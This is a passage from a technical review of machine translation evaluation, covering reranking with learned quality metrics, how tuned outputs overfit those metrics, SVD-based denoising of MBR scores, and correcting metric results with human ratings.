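|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 62.55 | −3.50 | 70.94 |
| 3B | 8 | 31.7 | 27.2 | 65.25 | −2.84 | 74.72 |
| 3B | 1,024 | 31.7 | 27.4 | 65.82 | −2.58 | 77.70 |
| 7B | 1 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 64.59 | −3.10 | 73.62 |
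| 7B | 8 | 35.8 | 30.5 | 66.60 | −2.52 | 77.00 |
| 7B | 1,024 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 67.01 | −2.31 | 79.12 |
| 72B | 1 | 40.6 | 34.0 | 67.33 | −2.53 | 77.33 |
| 72B | 8 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 67.96 | −2.27 | 79.46 |
| 72B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 34.5 | 68.04 | −2.14 | 80.90 |

The learned metrics rose at every step, while BLEU rose a little and then levelled off or fell back. Both lexical metrics peaked at 16 to 32 candidates when averaged over the six language pairs with plentiful training data.

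The learned metrics also differed in how early their scores rose as the number of candidates grew. Across the four model sizes with published English–Chinese scores, the first eight candidates produced 83 to 89 percent of the total gain on ReMedy, 67 to 73 percent on MetricX, and 56 to 72 percent on xCOMET. The remaining thousand or so candidates thus tended to account for a larger share of the gain on xCOMET than on the other two. Because xCOMET is CometKiwi's closest relative among the five, later gains may increasingly reflect errors that the two share. However, the metrics' scales are not strictly comparable, and ReMedy's may flatten out near the top.

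Relying on xCOMET alone could have led to a wrong conclusion. On xCOMET, the best of 1,024 translations from the 3B model scored 77.70, while a single translation from the 72B model scored 77.33. The 72B model did better on the other four metrics, though only narrowly on MetricX.

### What the Japanese ratings confirm

For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments per model size using Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. The human reference averaged 73.49.

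| Model | One candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

The ratings rose for all five models, as the learned metrics did. Tan and colleagues conclude that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently outperform larger models with one. That holds in seven of the ten possible comparisons, though the margin is less than half a point in two of those seven. The 3B model with 1,024 candidates was still rated well below the 72B model with one, so xCOMET's higher score for the small model in Chinese was probably wrong too.

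The baseline here is one random sample from the model, so these gains do not contradict Google's finding that selection by a single metric generally failed to beat greedy decoding. The raters saw no outputs selected from between 2 and 512 candidates, so their ratings cannot show whether quality kept rising after the first eight candidates, as xCOMET scores did, or nearly stopped rising, as ReMedy scores did.

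### When the learned metrics agreed and were wrong

On English–Icelandic, the learned metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, but BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. The smaller models were weak in Icelandic and sometimes switched to Chinese. In one example, CometKiwi scored a single garbled Icelandic translation at 0.30 and the best of 1,024 candidates, which was almost entirely in Chinese, at 0.80.

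CometKiwi is already known to handle output in the wrong language poorly. The rise in MetricX, xCOMET and ReMedy scores is more surprising, because those metrics used an Icelandic reference. A developer who trusted the majority of the five metrics would have missed the problem. BLEURT-20 might have detected it, given its results on the wrong-language tests in *ACES*, but the study did not include it.

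The five metrics are therefore not five independent checks. BLEU and chrF++ share no training with CometKiwi, but they tend to penalise unusual wording. xCOMET belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, while MetricX is related to it mainly through the WMT ratings. (Tan and colleagues describe CometKiwi as fine-tuned from XLM-R, a third account of its language model.) ReMedy, which Tan developed with Christof Monz, learns from human preferences between translations, which probably also come from WMT ratings. MetricX and ReMedy are the best learned checks of the five, but they are only partly independent of CometKiwi.

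A held-out metric can expose errors specific to the tuning metric even when the two are closely related. In *Quality-Aware Decoding*, Koneru, Huck and colleagues (2025) reranked English–German translations with XCOMET-XL and compared them with translations produced by using a quality estimation model to guide generation word by word. XCOMET-XL scored the reranked translations slightly higher, by 86.56 to 86.36. The larger XCOMET-XXL gave higher scores to the guided translations, by 88.95 to 87.79, and so did MetricX.

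Tan and colleagues also tested training on a metric by reproducing MT-R1-Zero, a reinforcement-learning method, with a larger CometKiwi as the reward. The 3B model ended up below the untuned model on all five English–Chinese scores, so any one of the metrics would have been enough to detect the failure. For the 7B model, the learned metrics rose but BLEU fell from 35.2 to 27.8. Reranking the untuned 7B model's translations raised the learned metrics more than tuning did, without lowering BLEU. There are no human ratings for Chinese, so it is unclear whether tuning improved the 7B model.

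### Filtering noise out of MBR scores

Another approach is to change how a metric selects translations so that its errors affect the selection less. Google's researchers did this by combining several metrics. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use a single metric and try to remove the noise from its scores.

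They first measured how selecting translations with one metric affects their scores on the others. A small translation model, M2M100, produced 256 candidates for each sentence of the WMT22 English–German test set, and MBR decoding compared them with 256 sampled translations as references. The table shows the change in each score relative to sampled output without MBR decoding. All scores have a maximum of 100.

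| Selected by | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.90 | +0.58 | −0.12 | −0.19 | +0.78 | −0.51 |
| chrF | +0.09 | +2.05 | +0.97 | +0.60 | +1.13 | +0.55 |
| BLEURT | −1.38 | −0.09 | +7.36 | +2.04 | +0.86 | +1.23 |
| COMET | −0.50 | +0.55 | +3.34 | +8.00 | +0.94 | +4.86 |
| BERTScore | +0.04 | +1.03 | +0.93 | −0.06 | +1.92 | −0.12 |

BLEURT and COMET scores again rose less than half as much when the metric was held out as when it was used for selection. CometKiwi scores rose about four times as much when selection used COMET, a related metric, as when it used BLEURT.

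Soetedjo and colleagues treat the larger gain on the tuning metric as evidence of overfitting. But selecting by a metric normally raises that metric the most, even when the translations improve. Selection by chrF, for instance, raised all six scores.

The largest BLEU drop reported for standard MBR decoding is 2.649 points, with BLEURT as the selection metric and only four references. Much of that drop probably comes from having so few references. BLEU fell by 1.693 points with four references even when it was the selection metric, and the drop with BLEURT selection shrank to 1.380 points with 256 references.

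The proposed remedy works on the table of scores that MBR decoding produces for each sentence. Each row of this matrix $A$ is a candidate, each column is a reference, and each entry is the metric's score for that pair. After putting the scores on a standard scale, the researchers apply singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size:

$$A = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad \hat{A} = U_k\Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

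They keep only the $k$ largest patterns, where $k$ is 1, 2 or 3, and select the candidate with the highest average in the simplified matrix $\hat{A}$. They expect the large patterns to reflect real agreement among the translations and the small ones to reflect metric noise. The largest pattern accounts for 76.5 percent of the variation in COMET scores and 48.4 percent of the variation in BLEU scores.

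This can remove erratic errors in individual comparisons, but not a consistent bias. Suppose one candidate deserves 0.70 against every reference and gets it, while another deserves 0.69 but always gets 0.71 because the metric overrates its style. These scores fit a single pattern perfectly, so the method keeps the bias and selects the wrong candidate. Consistent bias is also the kind of error that a related held-out metric is most likely to share.

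The improvements are small. When BLEURT was the selection metric and the researchers kept one pattern, BLEU rose by 0.56 compared with ordinary MBR decoding and BLEURT fell by 1.01. The other four held-out metrics rose by between 0.07 and 0.21, none of them significantly. BLEURT was still 6.35 points above the baseline, so most of its gain remained. With two patterns kept, all five held-out metrics rose significantly, but none by as much as 0.2. When BLEU was the selection metric, the method lowered the average held-out score.

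Soetedjo and colleagues claim an improvement without human ratings to support it. They argue that automatic metrics are enough because their aim is to reduce overfitting, not to please human raters. But a higher BLEU score may only reflect more predictable wording, and the gains on the learned metrics are too small to show whether the translations improved.

### Correcting a metric with human ratings

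Human ratings can be used to correct a metric's result as well as to check it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method, prediction-powered inference, to compare two translation systems. People rate both systems' translations of a random sample of segments, and a metric scores the whole test set. The method measures how far the metric's scores differ from the ratings on the sample and uses this to correct the metric's result. MintAdjust, by contrast, corrects scores without human ratings.

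For each segment $j$, let $d_j$ be the human score of system A minus that of system B, and let $f_j$ be the same difference in metric scores. With $n$ rated and $m$ unrated segments, the estimated difference in quality is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rated}}\left(d_j - \lambda f_j\right)$$

which is the same as

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

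The estimate starts from the average human difference $\bar{d}$ and adjusts it if the metric indicates that the rated segments were unusually kind to one system. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the metric follows the ratings. The value that gives the most precise estimate is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d, f)}{(1 + n/m)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate 100 segments out of 1,000 and prefer system A by 5 points on average. BLEURT puts A ahead by 6 points on the rated segments and by 5 on the rest, so the sample was slightly favourable to A. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 20, the BLEURT differences have one of 10, and their correlation is 0.3, then $\lambda$ is 0.54. The estimate is

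$$5 + 0.54 \times (5 - 6) = 4.46$$

Suppose A's developers tuned it on a related metric, and BLEURT overrates A by a further 3 points on every segment. Its leads become 9 and 8 points, but the gap between them is still 1, and the estimate is still 4.46. A constant bias cancels out, even if the tuning metric and BLEURT share it. A bias that varies from segment to segment can make the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as the rated segments are a random sample.

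In this example the standard error falls only from 2.00 to 1.92. Without BLEURT, people would have to rate about 109 segments to reach the same precision, so the metric saves about nine ratings. In general, when many more segments are unrated than rated, the share of ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between $d$ and $f$. A metric that correlates weakly with the ratings therefore saves few of them, though using it does little harm.

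Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones from WMT data from 2022 to 2024. When they used only GEMBA, a metric based on a large language model, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30 percent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

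In one simulation with only 20 rated segments, the standard significance test found a difference between equally good systems 12.3 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent, because 20 ratings are too few to estimate $\lambda$ and the variances reliably. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores, stayed near 5 percent. Raters should score the same segments for both systems, because using different segments increased the variance on the WMT22 data by a factor of about two or more.

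The experiments average over all pairs of systems and do not test metric-tuned systems separately. The WMT22 data probably include the MBR outputs that the organisers generated for their own metrics evaluation, but the study gives no results for them. In theory the correction also applies to tuned systems, but the study does not test how much rating work a metric still saves once tuning has weakened its correlation with the ratings.

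### How accurate BLEURT-20 still is

The same study compares BLEURT-20 with newer metrics. The table gives the share of human ratings each metric would save, with its rank in brackets. The last column gives BLEURT-20's soft pairwise accuracy in ranking whole systems, the measure Pombal and colleagues used for Tower.

| Test data | Metrics compared | BLEURT-20, ratings saved | COMET, ratings saved | Best metric, ratings saved | BLEURT-20, ranking systems |
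|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | 31 | 10.2% (8th) | 14.0% (3rd) | 15.5% | 0.821 (5th) |
| WMT22 English–Russian | 30 | 6.9% (9th) | 10.2% (3rd) | 13.5% | 0.903 (4th) |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 31 | 5.1% (12th) | 9.3% (1st) | 9.3% | 0.853 (7th) |
| WMT23 English–Chinese | 34 | 14.0% (8th) | 14.9% (5th) | 18.6% | 0.869 (22nd) |
| WMT23 Japanese–English | 35 | 9.3% (3rd) | 9.6% (2nd) | 10.1% | 0.920 (17th) |

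Between 2022 and 2023, BLEURT-20 fell from near the top to the middle of the metrics in how well it ranked translation systems. Its age may be part of the reason, since many new metrics entered in 2023, but the language pairs and the type of human rating also changed. The difference in accuracy is also smaller than the drop in rank suggests. On Japanese–English, BLEURT-20 came 17th with 0.920, while the best metric scored 0.949. The gap was wider on English–Chinese, where BLEURT-20 scored 0.869 and the best metric 0.946.

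BLEURT-20 did better on differences between individual translations. For English–Chinese, it would save more ratings than MetricX-23 (6.1 percent) or XCOMET-XL (4.4 percent), although both ranked whole systems more accurately. The comparison may have favoured BLEURT-20 because the WMT23 ratings it used are a form of direct assessment, the kind of rating BLEURT-20 was trained on, whereas MetricX-23 was also trained on MQM.

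These results cover systems from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of how well BLEURT-20 separates today's best translations. According to Cohere, xCOMET and MetricX have trouble separating those.

For a developer with no human ratings, BLEURT-20's independence still matters more than its age when the model was tuned on CometKiwi or another reference-free COMET metric. On four of the five datasets, BLEURT-20 would have saved about as many ratings as CometKiwi or somewhat fewer. The case for BLEURT-20 is weaker when the model was tuned on MetricX, which is closely related to it, or on COMET-22, whose scores correlate strongly with BLEURT-20's. The case is also weak for choosing between two strong systems, where a loss of accuracy matters more.

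Correcting a metric with a random sample of human ratings removes its bias, so it matters much less whether the metric was held out from tuning. The metric's accuracy then matters more, and COMET would have saved more human ratings than BLEURT-20 on all five datasets. Tuning a system on COMET might reduce that advantage, so a developer could check how well each metric correlates with human ratings on a small pilot sample and use the better one for the main evaluation.
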